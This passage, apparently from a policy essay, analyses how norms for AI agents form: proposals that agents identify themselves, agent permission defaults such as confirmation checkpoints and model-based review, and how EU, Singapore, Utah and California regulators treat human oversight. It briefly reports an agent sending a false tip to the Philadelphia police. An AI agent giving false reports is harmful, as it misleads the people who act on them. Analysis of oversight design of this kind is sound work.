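Pattison and colleagues propose instead that people who may use a service should normally be allowed to send an agent in their place. Under their proposal, agents should identify themselves, and sites should block them only to prevent concrete harm and by the least restrictive means. They compare this to other kinds of delegation, in which a representative exercises a right the person already has. The group, which includes someone who works at an AI company, wants these matters "debated publicly before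 [they are] locked in privately".

The argument for delegation is strong when an agent does only what its user could do, such as comparing prices or cancelling a subscription. It is weaker when thousands of agents do this at once, or when their mistakes harm the site. The Philadelphia police had opened their form to the public but had good reason to object to a false tip from an agent. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would at least have let the police separate agents' messages from the rest.

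### Do the rules start from existing defaults?

The defaults of coding agents have so far had little success on the baseline test. Article 14, which the EU wrote before those products appeared, requires effective human oversight, and this could prove stricter than automatic review. Utah began by requiring a physician's approval because medical law already required a prescriber. California judged Waymo's cars by how they behaved around closures and police, regardless of the company's usual practice.

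Singapore's framework comes closest to matching existing practice. Its checkpoints resemble Operator's confirmations and Codex's requests to leave the sandbox more than they resemble Claude Code's original prompt for every edit. Its drafters may have learned from those products, or may have arrived at the same approach because approving every action is tiresome. The framework has a person review actions at the checkpoints, whereas Anthropic's default now uses a model.

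Existing defaults have benefited more from delay than from endorsement. The EU gave suppliers another 16 months before Article 14 applies to stand-alone systems, and American bank regulators left agents out of their guidance. This effect is weaker than AutoNorms predicts, because regulators who leave a practice alone have not adopted it as their standard. But the companies' settings apply in the meantime, and anyone who later proposes a stricter rule will have to explain why millions of users should change how they work.

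The Perplexity case comes closer to passing the test, but the practice came from a different industry. Websites had long decided for themselves which automated visitors to admit, and the court treated Amazon's refusal as part of what the law means by authorisation. Amazon had a legal claim and a reason to bring it, whereas most people affected by an agent's permission settings never learn what those settings were.
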